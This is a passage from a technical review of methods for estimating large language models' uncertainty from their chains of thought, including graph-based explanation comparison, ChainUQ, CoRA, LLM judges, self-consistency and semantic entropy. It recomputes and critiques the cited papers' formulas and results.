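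A list of steps is a crude picture of an argument that branches and joins up again. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, therefore have the model lay out its reasoning as a graph. They see the same gap in methods such as semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and leaves out the reasoning behind them. Their procedure has six steps:

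1. Ask the model which sub-questions it needs to answer in order to solve the problem.
2. Have it answer each sub-question briefly.
3. Show it these pairs and a worked example, and have it link them into a graph. Each answer is a node, and each sub-question is an edge (an arrow) leading to its answer. The graph runs from the original question to the final answer.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get several graphs. The experiments used ten responses per question.
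5. Compute the distance between every pair of graphs.
6. Take the variance of these distances as the uncertainty.

The question in the worked example is which season it is in Canada when it is summer in Australia. One branch places Australia in the southern hemisphere and another places Canada in the northern. They join at the observation that the two countries are in opposite hemispheres, which leads to opposite seasons. The published example then ends with "It is summer in Canada", which is wrong. This error may not have affected the graphs much, since the procedure never checks the final answer.

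The distance in the fifth step is an edit distance, the smallest total penalty for turning one graph into the other. An older language model called BERT converts the text of each node and edge into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The penalty for replacing one text with another is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so it is close to 0 when the texts have the same meaning. If one graph has more steps than the other, the extra steps are deleted. The penalty for deleting a step is 1 minus its average similarity to the rest of its own graph, so it is larger for a distinctive step than for a redundant one.

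The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, then finds the pairing of steps with the lowest total penalty. Suppose one graph has steps a and b and the other has c and d. If the penalties are 0.1 for pairing a with c, 0.2 for b with d, 0.6 for a with d, and 0.5 for b with c, the algorithm pairs a with c and b with d, for a total of 0.3 instead of 1.1.

As printed, the formulas match nodes with nodes and edges with edges by their text alone, ignoring which nodes an edge connects. Rearranging all the arrows in a graph would therefore leave it at distance 0 from the original. The formulas also add a penalty only for unmatched steps in the first graph, so a short explanation is at distance 0 from a longer one that contains it, but the longer one is not at distance 0 from the short one. Finally, the distance is a sum over steps, not an average, so long explanations tend to be further apart than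 short ones even when they differ no more per step.

### Variance or mean distance

Using the variance is a bigger concern, because variance measures how unequal the distances are, not how large they are. Suppose two explanations are at distance 0 if they make the same argument and 0.8 if they don't. The table shows four ways ten explanations could divide.

| Ten explanations | Mean distance, distinct pairs | Variance, distinct pairs | Variance, full table |
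|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine the same, one different | 0.16 | 0.102 | 0.094 |
| Two groups of five | 0.44 | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| All different | 0.80 | 0 | 0.058 |

Over distinct pairs of explanations, the variance in distance is zero both when the model always makes the same argument and when it never repeats one. Da and colleagues define the variance over the full ten-by-ten table of distances, which includes the zero distance from each explanation to itself. These zeros raise the variance to 0.058 when all ten arguments differ, which is still below the score for nine identical explanations and one outlier. A model that gives ten incompatible arguments therefore looks more certain than one that departs from its usual argument once.

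The mean distance puts the four cases in the right order and would probably be the better choice. But real distances are less regular than these, and the variance may often rise with the mean, so using the variance instead could lose little in practice. Da and colleagues test only the variance, which they also use in two of their baselines.

The mean would need correcting for the length of the explanations. It would still penalise a maths problem that has two sound solutions, because the explanations would split into two groups even if all of them reached the right answer. Da and colleagues consider this variation worth detecting, since one of the solutions may contain a gap in logic, but it could be noise for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

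### Correlations with faithfulness

Da and colleagues compared their uncertainty score with faithfulness, which they measured by cutting an explanation short and checking whether the model already gave its final answer. A good uncertainty score should be low when faithfulness is high, so the correlation should be negative. The table shows the Pearson correlations on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

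| | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1, distilled | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph distances | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.12 |
| Step agreement | −0.12 | −0.40 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Distances between whole texts | −0.12 | +0.09 | +0.15 | +0.23 | +0.28 |
| Entailment between whole texts | +0.14 | +0.68 | +0.15 | −0.08 | +0.07 |

Step agreement is the measure from Tanneru and colleagues. The last two rows compare each explanation as a whole, using vectors or an entailment model, and again take the variance. Another baseline, which uses the entailment model's raw outputs, has no negative correlation on GSM8K.

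The graph score does best for three of the five models here, and for three of the five on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. That is a reasonable record, but it contradicts the paper's claim that the method consistently outperforms the baselines. For the distilled DeepSeek-R1, the graph score does clearly worse than step agreement, and for Phi-4 its correlation has the wrong sign. Da and colleagues point out that Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B were the least successful at producing valid graphs. This can't fully explain the weak results, because on BoolQ the graph score worked better for Llama 3 8B (−0.24) than for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B (−0.14).

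Step agreement is the opposite of uncertainty, so it should correlate positively with faithfulness unless its scale is reversed first. Da and colleagues do not mention reversing it. If they didn't, the correlation of −0.40 for DeepSeek-R1 is evidence against step agreement, not for it.

Even the strongest of these correlations, −0.43, is moderate, so the uncertainty score accounts for only about 18% of the variation in faithfulness. Da and colleagues computed the correlations over 1,000 random sets of 20 questions, but redrawing the same questions does not add new evidence.

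None of this shows whether the graph score can identify wrong answers. A model can follow a faulty argument step by step to a wrong conclusion, and its explanation still counts as faithful. If a question is so easy that the model would give the right answer after the first step, the explanation counts as unfaithful. A score that tracked faithfulness perfectly might therefore be useless for predicting correctness, or even misleading on easy questions. Tanneru and colleagues also report a link with faithfulness, based on averages from five datasets, four of which fit the pattern. Their 20 tests on correctness are more relevant to whether the answer is right.

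### Checking the steps of one explanation

Comparing explanations also requires many calls to the model. With four sub-questions per problem and a separate call for each answer, ten graphs would take 60 calls. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated sampling by using a two-stage method to examine a single chain of thought closely. Its main tests used Llama 3.1 8B.

In the first stage, a small network estimates whether the final answer is correct. It has about two million parameters and takes as input the language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally for each word. A marker identifies the words that state the conclusion. Yu and colleagues trained the network on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

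In the second stage, a larger language model acts as a judge. It goes through the chain one claim at a time and marks whether the supplied documents support the claim, whether it follows from the earlier claims, and whether it helps to establish the conclusion. A statistical model combines these marks with the network's score, word probabilities and other measurements into a reasoning-based score. The final confidence is a mixture,

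confidence = α × reasoning-based score + (1 − α) × calibrated first-stage score

followed by a last adjustment for calibration. Yu and colleagues fit the weight α separately for different ranges of scores, using questions with known answers. Where the marks have proved informative, the reasoning-based score gets more weight.

The paper's main results are an average relative gain of 3.1% in AUROC and a reduction of up to 45% in ECE. The method's AUROC ranges from 0.625 to 0.759 across four datasets. The 3.1% matches the average gain over one baseline, another trained network. The average gain over the best baseline on each dataset is about 1.8%. None of the baselines uses repeated sampling, so the results don't show whether checking one explanation works better than comparing several.

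The AUROC gain also seems to come from the first stage alone, before the judge's marks are used. On HotpotQA, the final confidence has a Brier score of 0.049. This score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. About three-quarters of the HotpotQA answers are correct, and at that rate a well-calibrated confidence with a Brier score that low would need an AUROC of at least 0.87. The reported AUROC of 0.759 therefore can't be for the final confidence.

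The effect of the second stage is clearer in the Brier scores. The middle column of this table uses only the first-stage score, calibrated with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises.

| Dataset | Without the judge's marks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.157 | 0.049 |
| MuSiQue | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| bAbI | 0.197 | 0.148 |
| StrategyQA | 0.111 | 0.109 |

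These improvements are large on three datasets and almost absent on StrategyQA. On those three, the judge that marks the reasoning steps also decides whether the final answer is correct, while on StrategyQA a program compares the answer with the official one. Part of the gain may come from the judge agreeing with itself. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because two larger judges agreed with its verdicts on HotpotQA answers about 96% of the time. StrategyQA's yes-or-no answers can also be right by luck after bad reasoning, which would make the marks on the steps a weaker sign of whether the answer is correct. A test with independent labels on open-ended questions would help to separate these explanations.

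The 45% reduction in ECE, from 0.020 to 0.011 on HotpotQA, is the best case. On MuSiQue and StrategyQA, the full method was slightly worse calibrated than the best simple alternative. Yu and colleagues also define ECE differently from most papers. They treat a score of 0.1 as 90% confidence that the answer is *wrong*, so their figures aren't comparable with Becker and Soatto's.

### Training confidence to match the explanation

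The methods so far leave the model unchanged, but *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains it so that its confidence in an answer matches the support that its explanation provides. Confidence, C, is the probability the model assigns to the chosen answer letter after writing its chain of thought. A judge model that does not see the correct answer rates the support, Q, from 0 to 1. The rating covers eight points, such as whether the explanation uses relevant evidence, whether its steps are coherent and whether they lead to the chosen option.

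The training method is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, each response receives a reward, and the training makes the better responses in the group more likely. If A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = A(1 + 0.2T) − 0.2(1 − A)C − 0.1 max(C − Q, 0)

where T, kept between 0 and 1, rises with both confidence and support and falls with the gap between them:

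T = 0.6Q + 0.4C − 0.6 max(C − Q, 0) − 0.4 max(Q − C, 0)

Some examples show what this encourages.

| Response | Confidence | Support | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well supported | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.173 |
| Correct, poorly supported | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.003 |
| Wrong, well supported | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.195 |
| Wrong, poorly supported | 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.245 |
| Wrong, poorly supported, less confident | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.080 |

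The reward depends mostly on correctness, as it should. When an answer is wrong, lowering the confidence raises the reward most, but an explanation that convinces the judge also raises it slightly. The training therefore gives the model a small incentive to make its mistakes more persuasive.

Xiong and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 200 questions from each of three datasets and tested them on 500 others. Their main measure, the alignment error, is the average absolute difference between C and Q, and it usually fell, most consistently on the maths questions. Calibration improved less reliably. The method had a lower ECE than the untrained model, ordinary fine-tuning and training on correctness alone in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

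Confidence can match the support an explanation gives an answer without matching accuracy. The clearest case is Gemma 2 9B on the medical questions of MedQA, where training reduced the alignment error from 18.3 to 6.0 percentage points but ECE only from 46.9% to 42.2%. The trained model was right 55.6% of the time, and these figures imply an average confidence of about 98%, hardly lower than before. The alignment error fell mainly because the judge's rating of the explanations rose from 81 to 94 out of 100, even though nearly half of them supported a wrong answer.

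The ratings also depend heavily on the judge. Xiong and colleagues had three models rate the explanations from the trained Gemma, and the average ratings were 94, 84 and 79. The alignment error fell by all three sets of ratings, so the direction of the change is fairly certain, but its size is much less certain.

A side experiment in the same paper suggests a way to use a single explanation with less computation. Xiong and colleagues predicted whether an answer was right from surface features of the chain of thought, such as its length, its repetitions, and how often it contained words like "maybe" or "wait". On maths questions, this worked well for one model, Ministral 3 8B, with an AUROC of 0.820 before any training, but less well for the other two, which reached 0.665 and 0.694. On medical and science questions, the untrained models' AUROCs lay between 0.495 and 0.610, which is little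 better than guessing. The way an explanation is written can therefore help predict whether the answer is right, but this seems to depend on the subject.

### The price of checking

Answer agreement needs only the ability to run the model several times. Each method that works with the content of explanations needs something more.

| Method | Explanations per answer | Questions with known answers | Access to the model | Other models |
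|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | Several | None | Text only | None |
| Tanneru and colleagues | Several | None | Text only | Small entailment model |
| Da and colleagues | Several | None | Text only | Small model for vectors |
| Yu and colleagues | One | For training and for each new dataset | Hidden states | Judge, for every answer |
| Xiong and colleagues | One | For training | Weights | Judge, for training |

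The labels matter most when the questions change. For each new dataset, Yu and colleagues keep the first-stage network fixed but refit the second stage on questions from that dataset with known answers. Their description of the method as transferring to new datasets without further fine-tuning therefore applies only to the first stage. A user with a new kind of question and no answer key couldn't refit the second stage.

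Using a judge also means that checking a single explanation takes more compute than it appears to. ChainUQ's published running times are about 7 milliseconds for the network and 5 for the second stage, which is far too short to include the judge. The judge has 24 billion parameters, three times as many as the model it checks, and has to read every chain of thought. Anyone with enough compute to run the judge could also use it to answer the questions.

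### Judges and fluent reasoning

The main objection to checking explanations is that a judge may respond to how well the reasoning reads instead of whether it is right. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and it got 23.2% right. Ten judge models then decided whether each answer was correct, once from the answer alone and once with the chain of thought that led to it.

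Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of its own answers when it judged them without the reasoning, and 88.0% when it judged them with the reasoning. In one example, a question about the identity of the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video, the reasoning placed the song on the wrong album, continued plausibly from there, and ended with the wrong person, but weaker judges still accepted it.

A judge should pass right answers and reject wrong ones, but an overall pass rate mixes these two effects. The next table separates them for five of the judges. A pass-or-fail verdict is a score with two values, so it also has an AUROC. All the figures are calculated from the published results.

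| Judge | Wrong answers passed, without → with reasoning | Right answers passed, without → with | AUROC, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 0.81 → 0.74 |

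Reading the reasoning makes the two smaller models clearly worse judges, and Qwen3-8B ends up barely better than guessing. The three stronger models do not become more likely to accept wrong answers here, and Tu and colleagues conclude that such judges can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts were correct 84.0% of the time with the reasoning and 75.8% without it.

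That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because 76.8% of the answers were wrong and a judge that rejected every answer would be right 76.8% of the time. After reading the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught far more wrong answers but also rejected 44% of the right ones. It became much stricter without becoming clearly better at telling right from wrong. Its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.74, but this doesn't prove that its judgement got worse, because an AUROC from a single pass-or-fail verdict partly depends on how strict the judge is. Still, none of the three strong judges showed a clear gain in discrimination on these questions.

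Which model wrote the reasoning also matters. When Tu and colleagues used chains of thought written by DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, every judge accepted more wrong answers than it did without them. This is a worrying result for checking advanced models this way, because better models would write more convincing explanations for their remaining mistakes.

In a controlled experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the chains of thought. This made the argument less fluent without changing it, yet nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. The effect was stronger when the inserted facts were false. The judges therefore respond to both factual errors and fluency.

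How far this undermines the methods above depends on what information their judges receive. ChainUQ's judge has the source documents, marks one claim at a time, and affects the score only as much as past results justify. The judges in Tu and colleagues' experiments had none of these safeguards. The objection applies more strongly to CoRA. Its judge also receives background knowledge, but it rates how well an explanation supports the chosen answer, so a fluent and coherent argument for a wrong answer can earn a high rating even if the judge performs this task correctly.

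The objection also applies to Becker and Soatto's plausibility ratings, because the model rates its own explanations, as Qwen3-8B did when it accepted 86% of its own wrong answers. Methods that only compare explanations avoid this problem because they don't check whether an explanation is true, but they would give the highest score to an error that the model repeats in every sample.

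## The view that answers and stated confidence are enough

Some researchers keep a model's answers and discard its explanations so that fluent reasoning can't distort the confidence score. On this view, explanations matter because they make samples differ. When an unsure model writes out an argument, it can go wrong in different ways, and its answers then disagree. Those answers are enough to compute the score, perhaps together with the model's stated confidence.

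### Two routes to 25 miles

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced answer agreement, which they called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They mainly wanted to improve answers rather than measure confidence. They had a model write 40 chains of thought for each problem, kept only the final answers and chose the most common one. They reasoned that a hard problem often has several valid solutions but only one correct answer, while faulty solutions are less likely to agree on a wrong answer.

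One of their problems describes a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. When PaLM, a large Google model, always picked the most likely next word, it left out the second stop and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. A method that compares explanations step by step might treat these responses as partly different, but one that compares only answers would treat them as the same.

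Discarding the explanations also hides their mistakes. In two samples, PaLM correctly answered that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but one sample used slightly wrong population figures. Such errors matter only if one plans to reuse the argument as well as the answer.

Some of the experiments support the idea that explanations are useful because they create variety. With LaMDA, an older Google model, voting over ordinary chains of thought raised accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 17.1% to 27.7%. When the chains contained only equations, voting raised accuracy from 5.0% to 6.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the equations being too short to vary much. The low starting accuracy could also explain it, because voting can't help much when very few samples are right.

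Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its text, adjusted for length. With PaLM on GSM8K, the weighted vote was right 74.1% of the time and the plain vote 74.4%. The probabilities were so similar across samples that the weights hardly mattered. Accuracy on GSM8K rose with the share of samples that agreed, and they suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

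### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or letters. For open questions, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 when one option has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more options. Semantic entropy applies this to meanings instead of wordings, in three steps:

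1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. A small entailment model reads each pair of answers along with the question, and two answers belong together if each entails the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

If p(c) is the total probability of group c, the result is

SE = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

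The original method takes the probabilities from the model. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) implement a later version by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024). This implementation uses the share of samples in each group instead of these probabilities, so it needs only the text of the answers.

Suppose ten samples on the capital of Australia give "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Answer agreement is then 0.6, and the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. Without the grouping, agreement would be 0.4 and the entropy 1.28, so the model would look less certain just because it phrased one answer in two ways.

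The formula that Kuhn and colleagues print for estimating the entropy from samples averages −ln p over the distinct groups, giving each group the same weight however many samples it contains. In their own example, where Paris has a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1, this would give 1.20 instead of the correct 0.33. Averaging over samples instead of groups would fix the error.

They tested the method on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, with ten samples per question. On TriviaQA, the model's answers fell into an average of 3.89 groups when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the number of groups alone. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.66. The baselines did not include answer agreement over the same groups, so the experiment is stronger evidence for grouping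 by meaning than for using entropy.

### Three scores from the same votes

Answer agreement looks only at the most common answer. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, asked whether the rest of the votes contain useful information. They compared three scores. If n_1 of n samples give the most common answer, n_2 give the runner-up, and there are k distinct answers with shares p_1 to p_k, the scores are

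agreement = n_1 / n

entropy-based score = 1 − (−Σ_i p_i ln p_i) / ln k

first-second distance = (n_1 − n_2) / n

The entropy-based score divides the entropy by its largest possible value for k answers and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score means more confidence. With a single distinct answer, the formula divides 0 by 0, and the sensible score is 1. The table applies all three to the Australian example and to two other ways of splitting ten votes.

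| Votes | Agreement | Semantic entropy | Entropy-based score | First-second distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.23 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Agreement gives all three cases the same score. Semantic entropy is lowest for the 6–4 split, so it rates that case the most confident, while the entropy-based score rates it the least confident. The order reverses because the entropy-based score divides by ln k, and 0.67 is close to the maximum for two answers. First-second distance also gives low confidence when the top two answers are close. Two scores built on entropy can therefore rank the same questions in opposite orders, and which order is better depends on how models make mistakes.

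Lyu and colleagues ran the comparison on eleven models and nine datasets, which covered maths word problems, questions that combine several facts, robot planning, and working out family relationships. They drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4 and used five styles of prompt. One asked for the answer alone, and the others asked for an explanation first, in ordinary language, computer code or a mixture.

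Their main measure was the Brier score, or average squared error, where lower is better. The last column below gives the best competing method for each model. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this is stated confidence. For Codex, it is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked about its own answer, and for the open models, it is the probability of the generated text.

| Model | Agreement | Entropy-based | First-second distance | Best competitor |
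|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.191 | 0.324 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.384 |
| Olmo 7B | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.223 | 0.514 |
| Olmo 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.478 |
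| The same, after preference training | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.523 |

All three scores do better than the competing methods for every model in the table. The differences among them are small, and plain agreement is the best or nearly the best for most models. But a confidence of 0.5 for every answer always has a Brier score of 0.25, and for the tuned versions of Olmo, using 40 samples did almost no better than that. For the open models, the scores were also compared with only one other method, which was weak. The evidence here that agreement beats stated confidence comes from Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

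### What improved the scores

Asking for an explanation before the answer improved the Brier scores of all the GPT models, the two larger LLaMA models and both versions of Mistral, but not those of the smallest LLaMA or any version of Olmo. Lyu and colleagues conclude that explanations make large models better calibrated. That may be true, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy, which explanations raised too. A model that is right 60% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24. If its accuracy rises to 90% and its confidence to 0.9, its score improves to 0.09 even though its calibration was already perfect.

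The result still suits the view that the text is disposable, because the scores improved although no part of the method read the explanations.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of requests and good responses, had the opposite effect. It raised the Brier score of agreement from 0.183 to 0.216 for Mistral and from 0.202 to 0.239 for Olmo. Further training on human preferences raised Olmo's to 0.268, although the other two scores changed much less. The pattern is consistent, but it comes from only two pairs of models for instruction tuning and one for preference training. Nearly all the chatbots people use have had both kinds of training, so the finding matters if it holds more widely.

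Drawing forty samples is impractical for most users. Using GPT-3.5 with chains of thought, Lyu and colleagues found that three to five samples gave much more reliable scores than one, and that the gains levelled off after 15 to 20. This held on three of the four datasets they tried. The exception was the robot planning task, which may have been too easy.

They also tested whether the scores could separate right answers from wrong ones by choosing a cut-off on one set of questions and applying it to another. On GSM8K, all three scores had more than twice the macro-F1 of stated confidence. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. The scores' advantage therefore doesn't come only from stated confidence being too high on all questions.

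### Reasoning models reverse the order

Del and colleagues got a different result with three newer reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on 17 tasks covering mathematics, other STEM subjects, and a group labelled humanities that also includes law and business.

They generated ten responses to each question, each with an answer and a stated confidence, and repeatedly drew smaller sets from these ten to estimate how well a given number of samples would work. Within each set they took the most common answer, breaking ties at random, and computed three scores for it. One was answer agreement. Another was the average stated confidence, counting only the samples that gave that answer. The third mixed the two equally:

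mixed score = 0.5 × agreement + 0.5 × average stated confidence

The table shows the AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

| | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, two samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
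| Mixed score, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Mixed score, eight samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In STEM, agreement needs about five samples to match a single stated confidence, and with eight samples it is still worse than stated confidence averaged over eight. The mixed score with two samples beats both of the others with eight, on average in each of the three subject areas and on 14 of the 17 individual tasks.

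The gain in mathematics is less impressive than it looks, because a third of that average comes from AIME, a set of only 60 competition problems. One model, gpt-oss-20b, solved about 96% of them, which leaves two or three errors to detect, and the AUROC of its single stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.21. Without AIME, moving from one stated confidence to the two-sample mix raises the average AUROC from 0.737 to 0.816. This gain of 0.079, compared with 0.129 when AIME is included, is not much more than the 0.064 in the other two areas. Eight stated confidences would reach 0.812 without AIME, only slightly below the mix.

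Law is the clearest exception to the overall pattern. Stated confidence reached only 0.594 there with eight samples, which is close to guessing, so adding it to agreement helps little. Agreement alone reached 0.668, slightly more than the two-sample mix at 0.654.

The poor performance of agreement seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues' results. Their use of the Brier score can explain part of the difference, since it penalises inflated stated confidence even when AUROC does not. But Becker and Soatto used AUROC with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and also found that agreement did much better than stated confidence. The more likely explanation is that stated confidence has become more informative in reasoning models, while agreement has become less informative.

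Del and colleagues tested the second half of this by running gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort on questions from mathematics, physics and psychology. For the same number of generated tokens, agreement between samples was a markedly weaker measure of confidence with long reasoning than with short. One possible reason is that the model considers and rejects alternatives within a long chain, which leaves less disagreement between samples. Another is that a fixed number of tokens allows fewer long samples, and how well agreement works depends heavily on the number of samples.

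### Why two weak scores work well together

With two samples per question, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so it sorts the questions into two groups but can't rank them within a group. Stated confidence can rank them within a group, but it misses some of the questions that the model would answer differently the next time. An invented example with two right and two wrong answers shows how combining the two measures helps.

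| Answer | Agreement | Stated confidence | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Right | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.900 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.850 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.700 |

Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives four pairs. Agreement ranks two pairs correctly and ties on the other two, for an AUROC of 0.75. Stated confidence ranks three correctly, which is also 0.75. The mixed score ranks all four correctly because each score makes up for the other's error, which would be impossible if both had failed on the same answer.

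Real scores overlap more than this, but perhaps not much more. If each score followed a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and the two scores' errors were independent, combining the two-sample figures would give an AUROC of about 0.79 in STEM and 0.74 in the humanities. The actual figures are 0.80 and 0.75, so the mix does about as well as one could expect from two unrelated signals. This is only a rough check, because a score with two values doesn't follow a bell curve.

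Del and colleagues measured the overlap by comparing how the two scores rank the questions. The rankings were least alike with two samples and in mathematics, and they became more alike as the number of samples grew. The gain from mixing the scores was largest where the rankings differed most.

The exact weights hardly matter. Del and colleagues varied them across the whole range, and the AUROC fell only near the ends, where one of the two scores drops out. This makes sense with two samples, because at equal weights a full disagreement lowers the mixed score by 0.25, and only a difference of more than 0.5 in stated confidence outweighs that. The mixed score therefore ranks questions mostly by agreement, with stated confidence breaking ties.

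### The cost of each score

Becker and Soatto's stability score needs 15 calls to the model at five samples. The alternatives need fewer.

| Score | Sampled responses | Further calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed score | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Answer agreement | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stability score | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The number of calls is only a rough guide, because some calls, such as the stability score's ten one-word calls, are much shorter than others. Semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers, up to 45 pairs for ten samples, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that this takes little time compared with generating the answers because their entailment model is so small.

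Reasoning models use most of their compute on long chains of thought. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per response. Five such responses take two and a half times as much compute as two, before any of the further calls. If the model also wrote a new chain of thought for each of those calls, the stability score could take more than seven times as much compute as the mix.

Podolak and Verma compared how many tokens the methods used, testing a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 270 open-ended questions about facts and mathematics. To measure semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers generated without reasoning.

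| Score | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence, short reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |

For about the same number of tokens, ten quick answers gave a much better ranking than one answer with some reasoning. They also show that samples can differ in a useful way without explanations. But the two scores rate different answers, and the quick ones were less accurate. On the maths questions, they were right only 25% of the time, compared with 56% after short reasoning, and many of the extra errors were probably easy to spot. On factual questions, the accuracies were closer (47% and 53%), and the AUROCs were too (0.89 and 0.84). A user who wants good answers would have the model reason anyway, and asking it to state its confidence then adds very few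 tokens.

### What defenders of explanations can reply

None of these experiments combined the easily computed scores with a measure of what the explanations say. Wang and colleagues weighted votes by the probability of the text, which has little to do with whether the argument is sound. Lyu and colleagues changed the type of explanation but scored only the answers. The results show that a score can do well without using the content of the explanations, but they don't show whether adding that content would improve it.

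Del and colleagues came closest to testing this. They had the model read its own full chain of thought in a separate pass and rate its confidence, using three different instructions. The best instruction, to check the validity of the steps, gave an AUROC of 0.738 in mathematics, 0.764 in STEM and 0.715 in the humanities, on a somewhat smaller set of tasks. Asking for a confidence along with the answer gave 0.732, 0.772 and 0.700, so the extra pass hardly helped. But they tested these ratings as a replacement for stated confidence, not as a third signal alongside answers and stated confidence, and the model rated each chain without comparing it with others.

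There is also some evidence that the text contains usable information. Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek's chains of thought to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers that came up in each chain and estimated which one DeepSeek would settle on. The entropy of these estimates predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence after about 3,400 tokens of reasoning. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.57, where 1 would mean they put the questions in the same order. Since the scores perform about equally well but differ this much, combining them might well produce a better one, though Podolak and Verma did not try it.

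A fair test would start from the two-sample mix, add a score based on the content of the same two explanations, and check whether the AUROC rises on the same answers. Explanations could help most where both samples agree and the stated confidence is high, because those two signals can't separate right answers from wrong ones there. Beating answer agreement alone, as Becker and Soatto's score did on GPT-4, no longer justifies the extra calls.

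## Whether samples disagree when the model is wrong

Answer agreement and explanation stability both depend on the consistency hypothesis, which implies that samples disagree when the model is wrong. A model that makes the same mistake in every sample violates this assumption. How much this matters depends on how common such errors are and on whether the explanations still differ when the answers are the same.

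### More samples of the same mistake

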